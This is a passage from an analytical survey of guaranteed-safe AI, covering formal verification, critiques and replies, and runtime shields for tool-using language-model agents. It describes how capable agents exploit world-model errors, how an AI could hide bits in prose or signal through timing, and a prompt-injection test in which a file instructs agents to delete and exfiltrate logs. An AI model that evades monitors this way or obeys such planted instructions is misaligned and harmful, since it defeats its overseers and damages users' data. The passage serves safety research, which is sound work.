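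The change of course gives the proponents' case mixed support. Dalrymple's reason for it fits the prediction that AI will take over the labour of formal methods, and the new projects will test that prediction on real software. ARIA concedes that the specification may be incomplete and that the list of threats may omit real ones, so a separate team of attackers will spend one week of every eight-week cycle looking for weaknesses. The call excludes attacks that rely on badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or deceiving people. ARIA estimates that the attacks within scope account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost. The programme is therefore unlikely to produce much evidence soon on whether the same methods work with learned models of the physical or social world.

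Ammann also qualifies the claim that AI can speed up the work without being trusted. She writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A checker can catch a bad proof, but an AI may also have written the specification, and only people can catch a misleading one.

### Agents that verify their own models

ARIA's workflow produces a model, then a proof, then a deployed system. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that this order suits a fixed environment but fails in a changing one. He also considers existing shields too limited for changing environments, because they and related methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or fail to scale. His paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. It proposes a research programme and reports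 no experiments.

In his proposal, the agent learns a world model and an abstraction of it while it learns to act. A verifier examines the model throughout and issues a two-part certificate stating whether the agent's behaviour meets the specification in the model and how closely the abstraction matches the real environment. The second part would change as new data arrive. If confidence fell too low, the verifier could reject a risky change to the agent's behaviour or send the agent to collect more data.

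His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has seldom used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because there is too little data to support the prediction. A gatekeeper should do this, but the necessary mathematics is incomplete. Delgrange says that current estimates of abstraction error are overly cautious and often assume that the data never change in character or that the agent has already explored everything.

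For entirely new situations, Delgrange adds a loop between a language model and the verifier. The language model writes a small world model as a program in a formal language such as PRISM, which existing model checkers can analyse. The verifier tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, and the language model revises it. The robot then acts on the result, gathers more observations and repeats the process. Over time, the agent would build up a store of verified components to reuse in other tasks, which is what Delgrange means by a *foundation world model*.

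This would automate much of the modelling that ARIA's workflow leaves to teams of experts, but it would also remove a safeguard. People audit every change to the specification in Dalrymple's workflow. When a blocked corridor makes part of the robot's specification impossible to meet in Delgrange's loop, the language model rewrites the specification and the verifier checks the new version. That seems harmless if the old rule specified a route, but much less so if it protected the workers. A gatekeeper built on this loop would also need people to audit every change, even though waiting for them would slow down the adaptation that the loop is meant to provide.

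## The case that they cannot

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can write a world model good enough for a safety proof to mean much, especially for an agent with open-ended tasks. They rarely dispute that a checked proof would be valid. Andrew Dickson makes this case in the most detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. ARIA's Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered him and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

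Some critics think the project is impossible in principle, while others think only that it will come too late to help with dangerous AI systems. Better AI tools could meet the second objection by speeding up the work, but they wouldn't help if the project is impossible.

### Proofs about models of people and biology

Dickson starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of its landing computer had no internal bugs. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the same computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software verification would leave about 80 per cent of the risk in place.

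Biology is harder to model than a spacecraft landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful use of a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effect on people would require simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting conditions, and Google's map of one cubic millimetre of brain, a millionth of the organ, takes up 1.4 petabytes.

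Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks the framework only moves the problem to the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says its advocates must still convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Ammann answers that a safety proof needs a correct model, but not an exact one. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, gave a similar example in a comment on Dickson's essay. Conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can ever swing, so nobody has to simulate its motion forever to know that limit.

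Ammann proposes testing a virus by comparing every protein it encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect people. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

This answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do, but it doesn't show that the simpler model can be built. The protein test is sound only if someone can bound the error in every predicted pairing, and Ammann offers no such bound. She also grants that the larger defence system she would build around the test is beyond current capabilities. Dickson had also mentioned that someone could cause harm by using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into human DNA, so that no virus has to enter the cell by itself. Ammann's example of a successful abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose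 simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as she notes, it also lacked a certified error bound.

Omohundro also argued that physics already supplies complete laws for everything at everyday energies, so engineers could ground their models in those laws. Another commenter objected that engineers seldom derive their models this way. Instead, they fit the models to measurements at the scale they care about, because nobody can calculate how water freezes from fundamental physics without repeatedly consulting experiments. The objection is serious for sound abstraction because a model fitted to measurements does not come with a list of everything it leaves out.

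In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes that a safety board approve a list of DNA sequences and that DNA machines provably refuse all others. This is a much smaller claim than the one Dickson attacked. It is also much more achievable, because people judge which sequences are harmful and the proof only has to show that the machine obeys the list.

Dickson overstates his opponents' position when he says that most of them hope to guarantee failure rates of zero. He quotes *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), in which Max Tegmark and Omohundro do write of AI that provably cannot misbehave, but Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a bound on the probability of harm, which need not be zero. Dickson answered that only a bound very close to zero would be of interest, since a DNA machine that makes a pathogen one time in a hundred is not safe.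 He is right about that example. He also suspects that modelling the world well enough for a weak guarantee would take nearly as much work as for a strong one, but his only argument is that he can't see how else to do it.

Proponents concede the most about problems that involve people. Dickson observes that someone modelling the effects of a chatbot's answer wouldn't know whose mind to model, because the user might forward the answer to anybody. Ammann agrees that her approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individuals do. It could work where individual choices average out, as they do in the demand for electricity. A commenter on her reply asked for a sketch of a sound abstraction of human psychology, and the only one offered relied on limiting how much information the AI could pass to people.

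Institutions raise the same difficulty. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro propose formalising money, contracts and voting. When a commenter doubted that current philosophy could support this, Omohundro gave the example of proving that a voting scheme or a prediction market follows its rules. Such a proof is feasible, but it wouldn't show that the resulting decisions were safe. The commenter replied that it left out dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons.

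### Why control problems were easier

Shields have worked best where engineers already knew the physics and needed only a few measurements. Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield tracks six variables, all governed by well-understood mechanics. An agent that answers email, writes code and negotiates with suppliers has no comparable short list of variables that determine whether it is safe.

Even physical systems become hard to verify when other agents are involved. Dickson points to self-driving cars, whose makers have a strong financial interest in proving that their cars won't crash but still have no such proof, partly because a car's model may be wrong about how many people and vehicles are nearby. A commenter countered with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that researchers partly verified in 2015 and that American regulators now use. Another commenter read the research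 and found that the proof covered only a subset of the problem, with simulations for the rest, and assumed that aircraft respond correctly to commands. ACAS X shows that formal methods can contribute to a deployed safety system. It also fits the critics' pattern, because avoiding a collision between two aircraft is a small problem with known physics.

Even for software, knowing a computer's exact state isn't enough to prove that a program will do no harm, as a programmer commenting on Dickson's essay explained. One can prove that a program never overflows its memory, or even that it always behaves as specified. But that program could still send a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database server and trigger an undiscovered bug. To prove that this won't happen, the verifier would need the code of every system the program might reach. The programmer thought it feasible to prove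 software secure against attack, but knew of no technique for proving it harmless to everything else.

One commenter raised the same issue in the forum debate on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, calling a hand-built, readable world model "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. To be useful, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw. If it couldn't, a cautious verifier would never let any code run. The commenter thought a model able to make this distinction would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI it was meant to check.

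A defender replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification. Cryptographers prove protocols secure without modelling the people who use them, and engineers prove that a bridge can withstand an earthquake without modelling the climate. A modest model might likewise be enough to prove that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer. The critic answered that almost anything can influence a safety variable, so predicting that variable may be as hard as predicting everything.

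The defender is right about rules that can only be broken through a channel that engineers control, such as a network connection, because the model can ignore whatever happens beyond that channel. But when a rule forbids a consequence, such as injury to a person, the causes may lie anywhere, and the critic is right. Nearly all of the defender's examples involve the first kind of rule, while rules against harming people through an agent's messages are of the second kind.

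Ammann accepts a narrow scope. She recommends the approach for the kind of well-understood field that ARIA sought for its demonstrations, and expects many narrow applications to add up. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on her reply, is frustrated that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, then cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann can answer that secure power grids and software would reduce those dangers, whoever causes them. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the method a gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent.

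### Optimisation finds the model's errors

An error in a world model is more dangerous when a capable agent is choosing the actions. Suppose that one in every million plans a shield permits actually breaks the safety rule. An agent that picks a permitted plan for reasons unrelated to the shield's errors will almost never pick one of these. An agent that compares ten million permitted plans and takes the one with the highest reward will have about ten of them to choose from. If breaking the rule saves time or money, the plan with the highest reward may well be one of the ten.

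An agent can exploit the model's errors without being hostile or knowing that a shield exists, simply by searching widely for reward in a world where the forbidden shortcut is rewarded. Ordinary test results are therefore a poor guide to safety. A model may be wrong in one case in a million on average and still be wrong in most of the cases that a strong optimiser selects. A guarantee that shrinks as (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps, where ε limits the chance of a model error at each step, has the same weakness if engineers estimate ε from typical behaviour. The guarantee is valid only if ε holds for the actions this particular agent will choose.

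In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro observed that millions of bridges stand for decades because engineers follow precise design rules, and suggested that an AI could prove its designs follow them too. A critic replied that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still failed. The critic expected to find one easily. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and he wants proofs that cover everything a specified kind of adversary could do.

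He gave a good example of the difficulty with such a proof. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells. In the digital model of the chip this can't happen, because reading one cell has no effect on another. A proof about software that relied on the digital model would be valid but give no protection against the attack. Omohundro's remedy is to model the electrical behaviour as well and prove that programs never produce the dangerous patterns. That would stop Rowhammer, but only because people already know about it.

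The argument has force because learned models are sound only with some probability and under assumptions about the data, and an optimiser will tend to look where those assumptions fail. It would not apply to a model that included everything that can really happen, because a classical shield's proof holds for any agent and there would be no errors to find. A defender in the forum debate on Dalrymple and colleagues conceded the problem with learned models, using chess as an example. If a network has learned the rules from games, a proof based on it would be much better evidence than play-testing, but the chess program "might be targeting these errors" in the learned rules.

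The defender's safeguard compared the model's predictions with events and shut the program down at the first contradiction. Ammann likewise relies on a monitor and a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds remarked that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a little unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. More seriously, a monitor detects an error only after something unexpected has happened, and only in the quantities it measures. Detecting an error at that point can still help return a power grid to a safe state, but it can't undo harm such as the leak of a password.

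A capable agent might also hide something harmful inside an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so each use would convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This suits a mathematical problem with a single solution, but not prose. An email with ten places where either of two phrasings would do has 1,024 acceptable versions, enough to carry ten hidden bits. A commenter added that an AI could also signal through its response time or energy use. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of possible answers where uniqueness is too strict, but any limit tight enough to prevent hidden messages would make an ordinary writing assistant useless.

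### What computability theory rules out

A different argument is that no amount of modelling could be enough. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, for any property of what programs compute, no general procedure can decide which programs have it, unless all of them do or none do. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied related reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021).

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Take any harmless program *T* and build a new program *Q*, which first runs *T* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful. *Q* harms people exactly when *T* finishes, so applying Harm to *Q* would reveal whether *T* finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so Harm can't exist.

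The theorem is correct, but it rules out something that a shield doesn't need. Harm must approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. A shield may also refuse a program because it can't tell. If *Safe* is the set of programs that are in fact safe and *Permitted* is the set that the shield lets through, the two requirements are:

perfect decision procedure: Permitted = Safe

sound shield: Permitted ⊆ Safe

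No program can meet the first requirement in general, but many can meet the second. The simplest such program refuses to run anything. A more useful shield permits a program only if it comes with a proof of safety that a checker accepts, so it permits *Q* only with a proof that *T* never finishes. This sometimes blocks a harmless program, because *T* may run forever even when no proof is supplied. Undecidability therefore makes the shield less permissive but does not prevent it from being sound.

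Some of this loss is unavoidable, even with an unlimited supply of proofs. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms can't prove their own consistency, so a shield that relies on them must refuse the program. Omohundro was therefore wrong to claim, in a comment on Dickson's essay, that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. He cited Gödel's completeness theorem, which covers only what is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. He is still right that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs that are easy to verify and put a time limit on any computation they can't predict.

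Undecidability doesn't arise on a finite abstraction, because the elimination algorithm always stops and can therefore decide which abstract states are safe. The abstraction may still be unsound, and neither Rice's theorem nor Alfonseca's covers how well a given team can model a given system.

The theorems don't establish how much permissiveness a shield must lose in practice, and the loss could be almost total. If the shield can't distinguish a harmless script from one that exploits an unknown flaw, it has to refuse both. In another forum thread about the paper, a critic predicted that enough caution to ensure safety would paralyse the AI. A defender of the approach agreed that the most likely failure was an AI that does nothing, but thought that some valuable applications could still work, such as robots that install solar panels and talk to people only from a highly structured script.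 The loss would matter much more for an agent whose usefulness depends on talking and programming freely.

### Impossible, or too late

Of the critics so far, only Alfonseca and colleagues claim to have proved it impossible. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich comes close. Ammann quotes his objection that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because the proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. This is a good argument against an unconditional guarantee, but a weaker one against a guarantee that holds only under stated assumptions. Engineers accept such conditional guarantees for bridges, though it is much less clear what assumptions would be reasonable for an agent on the open internet.

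Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds mostly argue about what people can achieve. Dickson repeatedly limits his conclusion to the near term. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a varied portfolio of safety research. But he says the original proposal for DNA machines would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and he declined an offer to co-author the guaranteed-safe AI paper. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, he describes the difficulties of defining a world model and a safety specification as conceptual and, in practice, fatal.

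The dispute about timing depends on how much AI can help. Dickson expects AI to speed up proofs but sees little evidence that it can do the modelling. He argues that even expert-level AI wouldn't help much with the modelling, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant science. In his view, only superintelligent AI might be enough, and by then the safeguards would be too late.

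Ammann replies that AI assistants already help people write ordinary programs and should soon help them write formal models. As evidence of progress in proof, she cites a rise from 26 to 63 per cent within a year on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems. The 2025 benchmark study that ARIA cites also supports her on proof, reporting that language models' success rate at verifying Dafny programs rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. But Dickson had already granted that AI would get better at proofs, and neither result shows that AI can build a trustworthy model of a cell or a company.

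Dickson's argument about expert labour is weaker than it looks, because AIs could supply the labour. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI, working around the clock, would put in a million hours in just over four days. They could read the literature, write candidate models and check them for contradictions faster than any human team could. They would still have to wait for laboratory experiments and for measurements that nobody has made. AI labour may therefore close the gap quickly in fields such as software, where the needed facts are already recorded, but more slowly in much of biology and social life, where they are not.

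Hatfield-Dodds has called the research agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper had appeared less than a year earlier. ARIA is now less likely to produce that demonstration because it has turned to cybersecurity.

He did find one proponent willing to bet. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds put up $10,000 against $1,000 that this would fail. He wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three matching locks by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. A lock is far simpler than a cell or a company, yet the participants soon had trouble defining "pick". One asked whether a purpose-built device that worked in some unforeseen way would count, and another replied that finding a definition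 without loopholes was a large part of the challenge. They agreed to leave disputes to an arbiter.

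## A narrower proposal: shield the agent's tool calls, not the world

Most of the critics' examples concern bodies, minds and markets. A third position avoids modeling these by shielding only the agent's *tool calls*, the structured requests through which a language-model agent acts on software, such as reading a file or sending a payment. This shield would need a model only of what the tools do, and engineers usually control the software that carries out the requests.

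Baheri and Wei (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They treat the language model as an unknown controller and the software around it as the machine it controls. Because companies replace their models every few months, Baheri and Wei want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. It should limit the probability that the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a database, before its task ends, and it should be derived from logs that agents already produce.

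### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A language model's next action can depend on its whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies. Transcripts have no maximum length, so infinitely many are possible. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few predicates that an engineer picks for the application, such as "holds write permission" or "is inside a protected directory". A function φ maps each transcript *h* to the truth values of these predicates, which together form the abstract state.

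The actions are a finite set of tool call types. If a tool's argument matters for safety, the engineer can split the tool into separate actions, such as deleting a protected file and deleting a temporary one. The action HALT hands control to a person and ends the episode.

The shield is again a table of the actions permitted in each abstract state, and HALT is always among them. The model still sees the full transcript and can propose anything. If it proposes a forbidden call, the surrounding program can end the episode or have the model try again.

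In their main example, an agent works on a simulated file system with six tools: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT. Four predicates record whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. The predicates give 16 possible states, and combining these with the six tools gives 96 state-action pairs, far fewer than for Reed and Lahijanian's satellite.

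### Four assumptions and a list

The guarantee depends on four assumptions, and the first carries most of the weight. It is the Markov assumption, applied to predicates:

P(next state s′ | transcript h, action a) = P(s′ | φ(h), a)

Given the predicates and the action, the rest of the transcript must not help predict the next abstract state. This is plausible for a file system with a few structured tools, but much less so for an agent that writes a program and runs it twenty calls later. The effect of "run" then depends on the program's text, and no short list of predicates can describe an arbitrary program.

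The second assumption is that harm is permanent, so an episode that reaches an unsafe state stays unsafe. The third is that HALT is always safe. This is reasonable for many office tasks, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in worse condition than before.

The fourth is that the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent made it. A file system does this, but people may not, since a colleague could react differently to an email from a persuasive model than from a clumsy one. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity, so their certificate could cover whether an agent sends an email without permission, but it could hardly cover what the recipient does after reading it.

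The engineer must also list, for each state and action, every abstract state that could come next. Listing too many only makes the certificate looser, but leaving one out breaks the guarantee. The probabilities come from the logs, but the abstraction's soundness still depends on a person knowing what is possible.

### From logged frequencies to a worst case

The next step is to estimate how often each listed outcome follows each pair of state and action by counting outcomes in the logs. The usual error bounds for these estimates assume a sample size fixed in advance. But the agent that produced the logs chose its calls in response to earlier results, so the number of times a pair appears may depend on its outcomes. Baheri and Wei solve this by choosing a number *n*₀ for each pair before looking at any data. They use the first *n*₀ outcomes and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than *n*₀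 outcomes, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown. A company with years of old logs can't simply apply this method, because if it chose *n*₀ after seeing the counts, the sample size could again depend on the outcomes.

The true probabilities may differ from the counted ones by up to a radius β, which is measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes:

β = √( (2 / n₀) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

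Here *k* is the number of listed outcomes, *R* is the number of pairs in the table, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading for at least one pair. When an action has only one possible outcome, β is zero because there is nothing to estimate.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, δ is 5 per cent, and a call has two possible outcomes and 1,000 recorded uses. Then β is about 0.129. Any increase in the probability of one outcome must be matched by a decrease in the other, so each can differ from its recorded rate by at most half of β, or 6.4 percentage points. If the call ended badly in 20 of its 1,000 uses, a rate of 2 per cent, the worst case consistent with the logs is 8.4 per cent. Four times as much data would halve the margin.

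The calculation then works backwards from the end of the task:

V₀(s) = 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ max_q Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The first maximum is over the actions that the shield permits in *s*, and the second is over all probability distributions *q* that lie within β of the counts and assign probability only to listed outcomes. The value is fixed at 1 for unsafe states and at 0 for the state after HALT. The second maximum is easy to compute by shifting as much probability as β allows from the safest outcomes to the riskiest.

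Like Reed and Lahijanian, Baheri and Wei assume the agent behaves as recklessly as the shield permits, so their limit applies to the whole task, not just to each action.

Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the following holds for every agent behind the shield:

P(the agent reaches an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ V_T(s₀)

where *s*₀ is the starting state. The bound covers agents that remember everything, act at random or try to cause harm. Engineers can also use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it, because the bound holds for all possible shields at once. Baheri and Wei don't claim that covering every agent is new, since any shield does so by construction. Their contribution is to get there from logs that they did not control.

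To build the shield, the algorithm starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the certified risk falls below the chosen limit. It gives priority to actions whose removal would reduce the risk a lot and that an agent pursuing the task would seldom use. It always finishes, because a shield that permits only HALT has no risk.

The radius is a problem for a tool that can do almost anything, such as one that runs arbitrary commands. Harm has to be on its list of outcomes, so even after 1,000 uses without an accident, each use in the example above has a worst-case risk of 6.4 per cent. Ten uses would have a worst-case risk of about 49 per cent, and getting that below 5 per cent would take roughly 158,000 accident-free uses. That number is high partly because of the formula, since an exact bound for a single yes-or-no outcome would need only about 1,500. With either bound,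 the certificate would be based on the tool's accident-free record and not on any knowledge of what the commands do.

### Checking the certificate on a grid

The first experiments use a 7×7 grid on which Baheri and Wei know the true probabilities. Each cell stands for one abstract state, and the nine cells in the middle are unsafe. The agent has 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the most reckless agent is almost certain to enter the unsafe block.

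The algorithm built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes. The shield's certified risk was 7.2 per cent, below the chosen limit of 10 per cent, and its true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. An adversary that knew the weakest points reached the unsafe block in 1.0 per cent of 40,000 episodes, while a competent agent and a random one almost never did. The shield was stricter than necessary. It forbade 50.5 per cent of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5 per cent if the method had not discarded surplus data.

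A guarantee with 95 per cent confidence describes what would happen if someone collected the logs many times. Baheri and Wei therefore drew 100 independent datasets of 2,500 episodes and another 100 of 12,000, and built a new shield from each. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the 10 per cent limit in all 200 cases. It averaged 0.2 per cent with the smaller datasets and 0.8 per cent with the larger ones, because more data let the algorithm forbid fewer actions. These results are good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, and the grid was designed to satisfy them.

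### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The file-system sandbox is closer to the intended use. The agent has to make an authorised change in a production directory after getting confirmation. It can cause harm in two ways. It can give itself write permission in production before it has confirmation and then write or delete, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send data out. The logs come from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never does either, so they contain no examples of harm.

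Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and let an adversary loose behind each:

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the raw frequencies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | no certificate | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
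| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that relied on raw frequencies gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero. It therefore certified that there was no risk and blocked nothing, and the adversary caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treats an action that never appears in the logs as completely uncertain and blocks it if any of its listed outcomes could lead to harm. A competent agent completed the task 99 per cent of the time with any of the five shields.

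The shield prohibits 4.2% of the 96 pairs, which is only four pairs, so an engineer could probably have written it by hand after thinking about the two routes to harm. The certified risk of zero also suggests that the shield cut off practically every such route. If so, the result depended mostly on the engineer's list of possible outcomes and little on the logged frequencies.

### Language models behind the shield

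Baheri and Wei then put language models behind a shield built from the scripted agent's logs. They used three sizes of the openly available Qwen2.5 models, each at two randomness settings. Including the scripted agent, this gave seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The shield blocked forbidden calls and prompted the model again, and it halted the episode at the fourth blocked call in a row.

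None of the seven did any harm behind the shield in 1,050 episodes. Without it, the worst was unsafe in 84.7 per cent of episodes. The results for four of them, with the models at their least random setting, were as follows:

| Agent | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
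| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The largest model was unsafe only when attacked, and then it obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 episodes. The shield blocked the 39 injected deletions and nothing else, so the model's success rate didn't change. The middle model kept giving itself permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked these calls, the model often went back and obtained the confirmation, and its success rate rose more than tenfold. The smallest model always started with a forbidden call and never completed the task, with or without the shield.

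The experiment shows that one shield can serve several quite different models without recalculation. Its evidence on safety is weaker than 1,050 clean episodes may suggest. Baheri and Wei designed the sandbox, chose the predicates and wrote the list of possible outcomes, so there was no overlooked route to harm for a model to find. The models are also small and date from 2024. A harder test would put a far more capable agent in an environment with routes to harm that the designers had overlooked.

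### A test that can only refute

Because their approach depends on the Markov assumption, Baheri and Wei checked the logs for violations. For each pair of state and action with enough data, they compared the outcomes after different previous states. If the predicates capture everything relevant, the previous state should make no difference. They found no significant difference in any of 160 testable pairs on the grid or in any of 15 in the sandbox. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test detected a difference in 4 of 7 pairs.

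A detected difference shows that the predicates are inadequate. Finding no difference doesn't show that they are adequate, as Baheri and Wei acknowledge, because the test examines only pairs that occur in the logs and checks only for dependence on the step just before. Testing for dependence on earlier steps requires more data. When Baheri and Wei included the previous action as well, no pair on the grid had enough data to test, and the number of detections in the damaged sandbox fell from four to two.

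An engineer can instead state a limit on how far the system may depart from the Markov property. If the rest of the transcript can shift the outcome probabilities by at most η, measured in the same way as β, the certified risk over *T* steps rises by at most *T*η/2. For the sandbox's ten steps, an η of 0.01 could add 5 percentage points, which is the entire risk limit used there. The logs can't establish η either, because it must bound the shift for every possible history.

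### Predicting the agent instead of the environment

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system first released as Pro2Guard, also reduces an agent's history to predicates and learns probabilities from its runs, but it models what one particular agent tends to do in its surroundings. It learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state but doesn't include actions. In a kitchen example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. While the agent works, ProbGuard computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

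This is a model of consequences, since it can warn that the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. But a new agent would behave differently and need a new chain. The model also doesn't include actions, so the monitor can't work out which of the agent's options are safe. It either halts the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt, which the agent can ignore.

In simulated household tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini was unsafe in 40.6 per cent of runs and completed 59.4 per cent of tasks. Halting it whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90 per cent cut unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but also cut task completion to 10.4 per cent. Issuing warnings instead, at the same threshold, left 14.1 per cent of runs unsafe and task completion at 47.7 per cent.

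Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, where it predicted every violation. Its earliest warning came nearly 39 seconds before the violation, at a threshold that also raised an alarm on every safe run they tried. At a threshold with no false alarms, the earliest warning came about 16 seconds before.

They learned each chain from only 30 runs, but by their own analysis they would need between 530 and 100,000 to certify the household chains. The results therefore show a useful warning system, not a guarantee. They too name the Markov assumption as a threat, and note that their error bounds don't cover badly chosen predicates.

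### Rules without a model

Most other recent gates for tool calls, like the earlier AgentSpec, check each call against written rules and have no learned model of consequences. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the rules in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In their tests of five Qwen models on a customer-service benchmark, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbade without the gate, and none with it. This shows that the gate applies its rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules prevent harm.

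Such gates also add little delay. *NOMOS* (2026) describes one that decides in microseconds, using only facts from tool results and the user's messages and ignoring the model's own claims. For comparison, the paper reimplements a system in which a second language model reads the dialogue before every call that changes something. Simulations took 74 per cent longer on average with that system.

A rule that checks only the next call can miss dangers that build up over several steps, so some designs add memory or planning. *Sapien* (2026) compiles a policy into an automaton that keeps track of earlier calls. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds an automaton from logs of harmless runs and permits only the sequences it contains. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) works out what state a call would lead to before letting it run. *Is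 Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) cites *One Automaton to Rule Them All: NeuroSymbolic Shields to Govern AI Agents*, which, judging by its title, seems to take a similar approach.

*MENTOR* (2026) comes closest to the classical shield. It turns temporal-logic rules into a game between the agent and its environment on a finite graph, and uses the solution to block tool calls or suggest better ones. The graph comes from the written requirements, so nobody has to estimate probabilities. But some tool output is ordinary text, and a language model has to identify which predicates that text makes true. If it identifies the wrong ones, the shield can apply a correct rule to the wrong state.

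### Rehearsing a command before it counts

All of these gates depend on knowing what a call will do, which can be very hard to tell from the text of a shell command or script. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, first runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds back anything it tries to send over the network. If the observed effects comply with the rules, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the network traffic. Otherwise, it discards everything.

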